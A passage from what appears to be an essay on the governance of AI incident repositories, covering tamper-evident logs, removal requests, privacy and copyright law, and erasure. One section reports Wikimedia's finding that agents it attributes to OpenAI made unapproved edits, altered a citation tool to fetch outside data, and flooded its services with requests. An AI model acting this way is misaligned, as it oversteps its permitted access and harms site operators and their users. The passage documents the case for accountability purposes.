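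Birkholz and colleagues say that people can sign false statements and choose which of their statements to register. They also allow an operator whose signing key has been stolen to roll the log back to a point before the theft. This is reasonable after a real theft, but a dishonest operator could falsely claim a theft to remove recent entries. Old receipts and witnesses' signatures would show what the rollback removed, and outsiders could then ask why.

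The same statement can go into several logs, each of which has its own policy and issues its own receipt. This may be most practical for a small repository, which could send its log entries to a university or library that runs the software and has no say in moderation decisions.

### Wikipedia and the AI Incident Database

Readers can trace every edit to Wikipedia, according to eWeek's *Wikipedia Tells AI Firms to Stop Scraping and Pay*. But administrators can hide the text of an old version from the public, and a smaller group of trusted users can hide it from ordinary administrators too. They have good reasons, such as libel or a published home address. The page history usually keeps a line showing that something was there, but readers have to trust the people who hid it about what it was.

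The history is also ordinary in the first table's sense, so whoever controls the servers could in principle rewrite it. Many people keep copies of Wikipedia, which makes rewriting risky and provides some of the protection that witnesses would, though nobody planned the copies as a formal check.

The AI Incident Database offers snapshots, which are downloadable copies of its data from a particular moment. Atherton and McGregor describe them as useful for audits, historical comparison and recovery, and warn that they can lag behind the live site. An outsider can compare two snapshots to list every title, tag and entry that differs, but will miss any change that was reversed in between. For example, the comparison wouldn't show that a company's tag had vanished from an entry on the day of a product launch if the tag returned before the next snapshot.

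Somebody could also replace an old snapshot on the database's site. Outsiders can guard against this without anyone's permission by downloading each snapshot, hashing it and having the hash timestamped. If two versions later appeared, the timestamped hash would show which one existed at the time.

The guide's rule against silently changing an incident's boundary relies on the moderator who makes the change to write a note. A log that recorded every change automatically would also reveal changes that moderators forgot to note or chose not to disclose.

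Merging two tags for one company can raise its incident count even when no incidents have been added. Suppose 12 incidents carry the tag "Example AI", 9 carry "Example AI Inc.", and 3 of these carry both. After a merge, the company's page lists 12 + 9 − 3 = 18 incidents. A reader who saw 12 yesterday might think there had been six new incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this effect and advise them to record the date they used the data.

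The merge in this example is correct, and the old count was too low. A mistaken merge, say of a company with a subsidiary that should have its own tag, is worse because moderators can't undo it with the ordinary tools. The retired tag's page redirects to the surviving one, so readers can still see that a merge took place, but they can't tell from the merged tag alone which entries originally had which tag. The guide tells moderators to stop editing if they suspect a bad merge, since repairing it may require recovering the database.

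It also asks them to note consequential merges in maintenance notes or an audit log, and to save the identifiers, the names and one affected incident before an unusually important merge. Saving the full list of affected incidents would be better, because if each merge's log entry contained that list with the old tags, a moderator could reverse a mistake and an outsider could recalculate the company's count for any date.

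### The edits Wikimedia attributes to OpenAI's agents

A public edit history recently helped the Wikimedia Foundation investigate AI agents on its sites. On October 5, 2026, the Foundation announced that it had found activity by agents it believes OpenAI operated. It had started looking after reports that such agents had tried to break into other websites. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes at length from the announcement by the Foundation's Selena Deckelmann. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) links to a list of the edits, which the Foundation published in a file dated October 4.

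Almost all of the edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice areas that readers don't normally see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation considers these edits "potentially malicious" and believes the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other sites. Wikipedia allows automated accounts if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had asked for approval.

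The agents also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool. They made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May. The Foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate with one another.

Nobody has shown that the agents changed what an encyclopedia article says. The case is still useful for judging edit histories because Wikipedia had kept even the sandbox edits, which hardly anyone would have missed if they had been deleted. Investigators could therefore list the edits months later, and outsiders could look them up in the public history. Investigators couldn't do the same for a repository that discards rejected submissions and failed login attempts.

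The history was less helpful in showing who was responsible, because it identifies an editor only by an account or an address. The Foundation had to work out from other evidence who was behind it. It describes its conclusion as a belief and says that attribution took considerable effort. Neither Greig nor Bot Mutiny reports what tied the edits to OpenAI, and OpenAI did not respond to The Record's request for comment. OpenAI's own records could help settle the matter. According to Bot Mutiny, the company was reviewing 50 petabytes of them for unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

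The Foundation is also an interested party, since it pays for the traffic that AI companies cause and has asked them to pay for using its content. Publishing the list was therefore better than publishing only a total, because OpenAI or anyone else can dispute a particular edit.

A Merkle tree could have proved that nobody altered the edits after the agents made them, but it would not have helped identify who ran the agents. An AI repository has the same problem if a person or an agent takes over a moderator's account. Requiring each moderator to sign decisions with a key on a separate device would make such a takeover harder. The log would then show which key approved each change, but the repository would still need to know who was holding the device.

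## Removal requests and the case for keeping the record

A tamper-evident log reveals deletions, but some deletions are justified. An entry may name a victim who wants to be left alone, reproduce an article without permission, or accuse a company of something that never happened. Companies also ask moderators to remove accurate entries. Moderators have to tell these requests apart, often from one short email, and the moderator who reads it may work for the company that sent it.

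### Six kinds of request

| Who asks, and why | Example from the refund case | Law they might use | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmed person who wants privacy | The transcript shows the customer's name and address | EU right to erasure | Remove the personal details and keep the event |
| An employee named in a report | The shop's support manager signed the refusal | EU right to erasure | Replace the name with the job title |
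| The owner of the copyright in a report | A newspaper objects to a full copy of its article | US copyright notice | Replace the text with a link and keep the entry |
| Someone who says the entry is false and damaging | The shop says it paid the refund | Defamation | Check the facts and correct any error |
| Someone worried about dangerous detail | The transcript contains a prompt that makes the chatbot issue refund codes | Usually none | Withhold that passage for a fixed time |
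| A company worried about its reputation | The developer says the entry is hurting sales | None, if the entry is accurate | Keep the entry and offer a reply |

A complaint about reputation can be presented as a different legal claim. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, describes such complaints in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026). In the second half of 2025, lawyers and private individuals cited EU privacy law and the EU's Digital Services Act to demand the removal of posts they considered defamatory.

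A moderator can ask what would satisfy the person making the request. If the support manager wants privacy, replacing the name with "a support manager" should be enough. If the developer's lawyers wrote on the manager's behalf and still want the whole entry removed, privacy probably isn't their main concern.

Requests to remove dangerous detail are harder to judge, because a company can argue that any description of a fault helps attackers. A repository could choose to withhold a passage only if it would help someone repeat the harm and the company hasn't fixed the fault yet. It should set a date for reviewing the passage, or a temporary restriction will become permanent because nobody remembers it.

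### The EU right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Under Article 17, an organization must erase someone's data without undue delay if one of six grounds applies:

- It no longer needs the data for the purpose it had.
- The person withdraws their consent, and the organization has no other legal basis for using the data.
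- The person objects, and the organization has no overriding reason to continue.
- It used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- It collected the data while offering online services to a child.

Repositories rarely ask victims for consent, so most removal requests would rest on an objection. The repository then has to show compelling reasons for keeping the data.

Article 17 also has five exceptions. An organization can keep whatever data it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or official task, for public health, or for legal claims. It can also keep data for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, but only if erasing the data would probably prevent or seriously impair that work.

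The exceptions for expression and research protect most of an entry about a wrongful arrest, but probably not the arrested man's name, since researchers can count such arrests using the police force, the software and the date. The archiving exception may not apply to a volunteer repository, because the regulation's preamble describes archives as bodies with a legal duty to preserve records.

The organization has a month to respond, which it can extend by two months if the request is complicated. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell the person how to complain to a regulator. If it has to erase data it has published, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data. This may be the hardest part for a repository that offers downloads of its whole database.

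Companies have no rights under Article 17. Their employees do, so a company could ask an employee to make the request instead. The regulation doesn't protect dead people either, although EU countries can pass their own rules. Some of the most serious AI incidents involve a death, and the family could use Article 17 only for information about themselves.

The GDPR can apply to an American repository if it offers its service to people in the EU. The AI Incident Database's *Privacy Policy* says that people in GDPR countries may have a right to deletion. But the policy describes the data the site collects from visitors and submitters, and sets out no procedure for people named in entries.

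### Copyright notices

US copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. A newspaper may be able to make a repository take down a copy of its article, but it can't use copyright to remove the repository's own account of the event.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 sets out a procedure for material that users post on a website:

1. The owner sends a signed notice that identifies the work and the copy, gives contact details, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorized the copy. The owner must also state that the notice is accurate, but the penalty of perjury covers only the claim to be acting for the copyright holder.
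2. The website promptly removes the copy and tells the user. In return, it owes no damages for having hosted it.
3. The user can send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. It must include the user's name, address and phone number, and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court.
4. The website forwards the counter-notice to the owner, and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

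An anonymous submitter can't use the third step without revealing their identity to whoever sent the notice. Suppose an employee of the shop submitted the refund transcript, and the shop claims copyright in the chatbot's answer. The claim is weak, since US copyright generally requires a human author, but the employee would have to give the shop their name to contest it. The repository would need to defend the transcript instead.

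The procedure protects a website only for material its users chose to store there. More than half of the reports in the AI Incident Database came from one of its own editors, so the database might have to rely on fair use for many of them. Fair use allows some copying for purposes such as research and criticism, but courts decide each case on its facts.

The AI Incident Database's terms of use, in force since August 7, 2025, follow the DMCA's requirements for notices and counter-notices and include a warning that a knowingly false claim can lead to penalties. They also let the organization delete or edit submitted content without notifying anyone. Website terms commonly allow this, and it is useful against spam or malware, but it also means a moderator with a conflict of interest could delete the customer's post without notice and still comply with the terms.

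Another clause could discourage people from submitting reports. Submitters vouch for the accuracy of what they send and agree to cover claims against the organization that arise from their reports, including reasonable attorneys' fees. A customer with one complaint about a refund might decide the risk isn't worth taking. A company takes the same risk when it submits a report, but it can afford the legal costs.

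The terms also limit what others could republish if the database removed reports under pressure. Its Creative Commons license covers the database's entries but not the full text of the reports. A rival collection could therefore copy the summary of the refund case, but would need its own permission or legal defense to publish the full reports.

### Defamation

Defamation law varies by country but generally concerns false statements that damage someone's reputation. In the United States, whoever sues must usually prove that the statement was false and that the publisher was at fault. In England, the publisher has to prove that the statement was true, but a company can sue only if the statement caused it serious financial loss or probably will.

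Adding "allegedly" offers limited protection, because someone who repeats a false accusation can be liable for it even when they attribute it to somebody else. Many US states protect fair and accurate accounts of court proceedings, so an entry based on a lawsuit is often safer to publish than one based on a forum post, even if the forum post is true.

Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from liability for what other people post. In Mullin's interview for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyer Jacob Rogers says that without legal protection, damages could bankrupt the Foundation. An AI repository has less protection than Wikipedia if its own staff write the entries. Section 230 would probably cover the customer's post, but not the title that a moderator wrote for it.

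Rogers also explains why websites remove true statements. A takedown takes one Foundation employee about an hour, whereas a hearing in the EU costs about $30,000 and a long case can cost several hundred thousand dollars. If a repository's operators think there is a 5 percent chance that a developer will take them to a $30,000 hearing, keeping the entry has an expected cost of $1,500. Operators who considered only their budget would remove the entry, however good the evidence for it was.

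### What websites receive and what they remove

The Wikimedia Foundation refuses nearly all requests to change its projects. In 2024 it granted four of the 664 it received, not counting copyright complaints. It received 532 in the second half of 2025 (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). A decade ago it received 304 in two years, so the yearly rate has risen about sevenfold. Only one of the 532 was based on the right to erasure, and it concerned a user account.

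Copyright removals differ enormously between services. Van der Sar (2026), in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*, gives the numbers for Reddit, and Microsoft publishes those for its search engine, Bing:

| Service and period | Copyright requests | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia, July–December 2025 | 11 notices | 1 (9%) |
| Reddit, January–June 2026 | 465,803 posts and other items | 258,855 (56%) |
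| Bing, January–June 2026 | 254.7 million links | 253.9 million (99.7%) |

These percentages don't show which service judges requests best. Bing counts only notices that meet the legal requirements, and many of its links may lead to obvious piracy. Wikipedia's volunteers remove most infringing material before anyone complains, so the few notices that reach the Foundation are unusual. The Foundation's counts also exclude the volunteers' decisions, so a company refused by the lawyers may still have persuaded an editor.

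Some notices are worthless. Automattic received 838 notices it could not act on from one company, Enforcity. It says Enforcity used AI to produce large numbers of notices about material that didn't exist on Automattic's sites, and it suspects that clients pay such companies for each report they file, valid or not. Two volunteers could spend weeks checking that many notices, and might be tempted to comply with them all.

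Other false notices target a particular critical article. The sender copies it to a new blog, backdates the copy, and then accuses the original of infringing it. Researchers at Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, have documented this trick. A moderator who receives such a notice about the refund post can look for an archived copy or a trusted timestamp that shows which version came first.

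### ANI against Wikipedia

In July 2024 Asian News International (ANI), an Indian news agency, sued the Wikimedia Foundation in the Delhi High Court for 20 million rupees, or about $240,000. Wikipedia's article on ANI said people had accused the agency of serving as a propaganda tool for the Indian government. The article cited news organizations that had reported this, including the BBC, but ANI didn't sue any of them. A company could likewise ignore the newspapers that reported an AI failure and sue the repository that summarized them, especially if the repository can't afford a lawyer.

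In August the court told the Foundation to identify three editors. The parties later agreed that the Foundation would forward the court papers to them and give their email identities only to the judge, under seal. Volunteer moderators of an AI repository might stop writing about a company if they expected to be identified in this way.

Wikipedia editors had written an article about the lawsuit. On October 16 the High Court ordered the Foundation to take it down within 36 hours, and the Foundation blocked access to it five days later. The Supreme Court overturned the order on May 9, 2025, in *Wikimedia Foundation Inc. versus ANI Media Private Limited & Ors* (2025), a judgment by Justice Ujjal Bhuyan. JURIST's *India Supreme Court reverses takedown order against Wikimedia on free speech grounds* (2025) reports that the order failed a test of necessity and proportionality. The judges added that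 courts "must always remain open to public observations, debates and criticisms".

The Foundation won, but its article had been unavailable for 200 days. A company that wants to hide an entry during a product launch might be happy with 200 days, even if it loses in the end.

The dispute over the article on ANI itself continues. In April 2025 the High Court ordered the Foundation to remove the contested statements, but the Supreme Court set the order aside as too broad and let ANI apply again. The next hearing is due on January 27, 2027.

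Governments also punish refusals. On November 30, 2026, a Moscow court fined the Foundation 10.8 million rubles for not deleting information that Russia had banned (Kommersant, 2026). Rogers points out that removing something to comply with one country's law takes it away from readers everywhere. A repository that obeyed every country would follow the strictest law on each subject.

### The arguments for permanence and for erasure

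Some people think a repository should never remove a published entry. Their argument goes like this:

1. Readers need old entries to see how a company's systems have behaved over the years.
2. Requests for removal come mostly from those whom an entry embarrasses, and the ones with lawyers ask most often.
3. Granting requests therefore removes more entries about some companies than about others.
4. Readers can't notice an entry that is no longer there.
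5. A repository should therefore keep every entry and fix mistakes by adding to it.

The third step holds even if moderators treat every request alike. Suppose Developer A and Developer B have 24 entries each. Developer A's lawyers request the removal of all 24, and Developer B's lawyers request none. If moderators wrongly grant one request in four, whoever files it, Developer A has 18 entries left and Developer B still has 24.

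The second step is the weakest, because it overlooks victims. A woman whose face appears in a fake explicit video has as much reason to ask for removal as the company that made the software, and readers can judge the company without knowing her name. The conclusion also assumes that readers see corrections, but someone who reads only a title in search results won't see a note at the bottom of the page.

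The argument for erasure starts with the victim:

1. People harmed by an AI system didn't choose to be in a public record.
2. The entry can go on hurting them, for instance when an employer searches for their name.
3. The entry's value rarely depends on who they are.
4. Nobody should have to bear a lasting harm that does so little for others.
5. A harmed person should therefore be able to have the entry erased.

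These premises justify removing the name, but not the entry. Other people harmed by the same system may need the entry as evidence that they weren't the only ones, and one victim can't give up that evidence on their behalf. The third premise also has exceptions, such as a plaintiff who speaks publicly about a case and wants to be named.

A right to erase the whole entry would also let companies pay victims to request removal. A developer could make the request part of a settlement, and moderators would see only a sincere-looking email from the victim. If the repository instead removes the victim's details on request but keeps the event and the company's name, the victim gets privacy and the developer can't use a settlement to erase the record. I therefore think the argument for honoring removal requests is compatible with the argument for keeping the record.

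### Five responses, from mildest to strongest

A repository can do less than delete an entry:

1. **Correct.** Moderators fix the error and keep the old version in the history. If the shop did pay the refund, but three weeks late, the entry should say so.
2. **Annotate.** They add a dated note when the facts are still in dispute, such as "The shop says it has no record of this conversation".
3. **Anonymize.** They remove details that identify a private person from the title, description, tags and reports.
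4. **Restrict.** They hide a passage or report from the public, but let approved researchers see it.
5. **Remove with a tombstone.** They take down the entry and leave a public notice that it existed.

Moderators should choose the mildest response that deals with the problem. Atherton and McGregor already prefer correction, and tell moderators to correct errors openly.

Anonymizing an entry takes more than deleting a name. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to the only pharmacist in a small town, everyone there will know who the entry is about. Moderators may have to give the region instead of the town, or the month instead of the day. They should keep the names of the company and the system unless these would also identify the person. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), EU privacy regulators announced new guidelines on anonymization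 in July 2026. A repository should consult them before deciding for itself what is anonymous.

A tombstone keeps the entry's number and web address, so links to it still work. It could read: "Incident 412 was published on May 3, 2026, and removed on June 9, 2026, because the customer admitted forging the only transcript. Two reviewers with no tie to the company approved the removal." Readers learn that the entry existed and why it was removed, without seeing the accusation repeated.

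A tombstone, the notice left in place of a removed entry, can expose the people the removal was meant to protect. The wording "removed at the request of the victim's sister" reveals something new about the family, and a link to the original article leads readers to the name that the repository removed. For private people, the only safe notice may be "removed for privacy reasons" and a date. The AI Incident Database redirects retired duplicate numbers to the surviving entry, but its guide describes no tombstone for entries that moderators remove outright.

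### Three cases

**A private victim.** A local newspaper names a retired teacher whom scammers cheated out of her savings with a cloned voice. She asks a repository to remove its entry on the scam.

Under the AI Incident Database's guide, moderators should have left her name out of the tags from the start. Atherton and McGregor give nearly the same example, an elderly scam victim whose identity adds nothing, and recommend a description such as "elderly scam victims" instead. They are more willing to name people who are central to an event, or who chose a public role as a plaintiff or whistleblower.

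But the guide also tells moderators to preserve the complete text of each report, and the newspaper's article contains her name. Removing her name from the entry does little if it still appears in the preserved report. The repository should cut her name from the public copy and mark the cut, keep search engines from indexing the old version, and ask people who downloaded the database to make the same change. It can't make the newspaper change its article, so she would have to write to the newspaper too.

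The developer in the refund case disputes a true report, calling it false and defamatory. The repository has the customer's receipt and a proof of what the shop's website sent. The developer offers no evidence but mentions damages in its letter.

The entry should stay, with the developer's reply below it. The moderators should still read the letter carefully, since a threatening letter can contain a valid correction. If the letter shows that the false rule came from the shop's own instructions to the chatbot, the moderators should change the title.

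If the company will sue anyway and the repository can't pay for a defense, it may have to remove the entry. It can still give the reason in the tombstone, as far as the law or a settlement allows: "Removed after a legal threat. The moderators had found no error." Sending the entry and its evidence to a university or another repository beforehand would give the company less reason to threaten, but the recipient would also take on the legal risk.

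A year after the report is published, the customer admits to making up the transcript. Atherton and McGregor warn moderators not to keep a confident claim just because an earlier source made it, but leave them to choose whether to revise or remove the entry.

I think the repository should remove the forged entry from all counts, leave a tombstone that says the transcript was forged, and keep the transcript in restricted storage so that moderators can recognize it if someone submits it again. If the repository only added a note, the entry would still count against the developer and appear in searches for its name. Deleting everything would be fairer to the developer, but journalists who had cited the entry would find a dead link, and the repository would lose evidence of its own mistake. The repository should ask the developer whether it wants to be named in the tombstone, since a public correction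 might help it or might only remind people of the accusation.

### Erasing text from a log that can't forget

Removing a report from the public page doesn't help its subject if a permanent log still contains it. A log can avoid this by never holding the text. Before it logs a report, the software generates a long random number, called a salt, and hashes the text and the salt together:

logged hash = H(salt + text)

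Only the hash goes into the public log. The text and the salt stay in ordinary private storage. When the repository has to erase the report, it deletes both, including from its backups, and logs the erasure as a new action with its date and ground. The old hash stays in the log, and because later hashes depend on it and not on the text, every earlier proof still works.

Suppose the software had instead hashed only a victim's name and the date of the incident, without a salt. Someone with a list of a million names could pair each with every day of a year and test all 365 million combinations in about 37 seconds, on a computer that tests ten million a second. With a secret 256-bit salt, they would also have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ numbers, which no computer could do. Long texts need a salt too, because anyone who had kept a copy of the newspaper article could hash it and confirm that it was in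 the log.

It might also help to hash the name and the rest of the report separately, each with its own salt. The repository could then erase the name and still prove that the remaining text is unchanged.

It is less certain whether this satisfies the right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed a similar problem in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in agreement, and its users can't easily delete anything from it. The board published a first version in April 2025 and adopted the final one on July 7, 2026. Erasure was among the recurring concerns that the EDPB reported from its public consultation.

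The board treats a salted hash as personal data, so the GDPR applies as long as the repository can connect it to someone. Once the salt is deleted, the hash "should not be linkable to the original data", provided that nobody has broken the hash function, leaked the salt or chosen it badly. An unsalted hash is generally not enough for a public blockchain. The board also rejects technical impossibility as a reason for not erasing data, and says that whether deleting the data held off the blockchain is enough depends on the method and the facts. Deleting the text and salt is therefore a recognized approach, but it does not guarantee compliance.

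The guidelines also don't fit a repository's log perfectly. They mainly cover systems with many participants, and parts of them exclude blockchains that a single organization controls for itself. But the board says its protective measures could be useful for any blockchain that holds personal data, and a log that outsiders copy raises much the same problem.

Receipts also complicate erasure. To prove that the repository accepted the original transcript, the customer needs both the text and the salt. If the customer keeps them, the hash can still be matched to the transcript after the repository has erased its own copies. This is harmless when the customer is the one asking for erasure, since they can delete their copies too, but it is a problem when the transcript contains somebody else's medical details. The repository can ask the customer to delete the receipt but can't force them to, so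 it should keep third parties' details out of the hashed text whenever it can.

The log's other fields can also identify people. The board warns that metadata may count as personal data, and a logged reason such as "the pharmacist asked us to remove this" would remain after the report was deleted. Moderators should choose reasons for removal from a fixed list and store any explanation where they can erase it.

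An interested moderator could also use erasure to hide a report that embarrasses their employer. Once the text and salt are gone, nobody can check whether the report contained private details. A second person should read the report before it is deleted, confirm that the logged reason fits, and sign the log entry.

### Who decides, and what to publish

The developer's employee should not decide on removal requests that come from the developer or concern it, for the same reasons that apply to admitting a report. But a victim who makes a privacy request shouldn't have to wait two weeks while the repository looks for a reviewer. Any moderator, interested or not, could hide a private person's details at once, and two disinterested reviewers could then decide whether to erase them permanently. This emergency power should never cover a whole entry or a company's name, or the employee could use it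 to hide the refund case during the week of a product launch.

Legal threats give every moderator a stake, even those with no tie to the company. The repository would have to pay for the lawsuit, and its moderators might lose their project or be defendants themselves. The Queensland government was in a similar position when it decided what to do with papers that might have been evidence against it. An outside appeals body should therefore decide whether the entry is accurate, while a lawyer advises on the risk. If the repository then removes an accurate entry because it can't afford to defend it, it can do so without claiming that the entry was wrong.

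If someone needs the material for a lawsuit, the GDPR's exception for legal claims may let the repository keep a restricted copy until the case is over.

For each request, a repository could publish:

- the date it arrived and the date of the decision
- the entry concerned, unless this would identify a private person
- whether the request came from a person, a company or a government
- the legal or other ground
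- the response, from correction to removal
- whether any moderator stood aside

A repository could publish removal requests from companies and governments in full, except for private details. A company may hesitate to send a baseless threat if it knows readers will see it. Automattic already tells users about complaints against them unless the law forbids it. A repository should do the same for people who submit reports, since they may have evidence that the moderators lack.

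Totals should show how many requests each company made and how many the repository granted. If moderators granted half of Developer A's requests and a tenth of Developer B's, an auditor would know where to start reading. The totals should also include informal requests, because a developer with an employee among the moderators doesn't have to send a legal notice. A colleague can mention the refund entry over lunch, and the moderator can soften its title that afternoon. Moderators should log such a conversation as a request from the developer, even if they think the change is justified.
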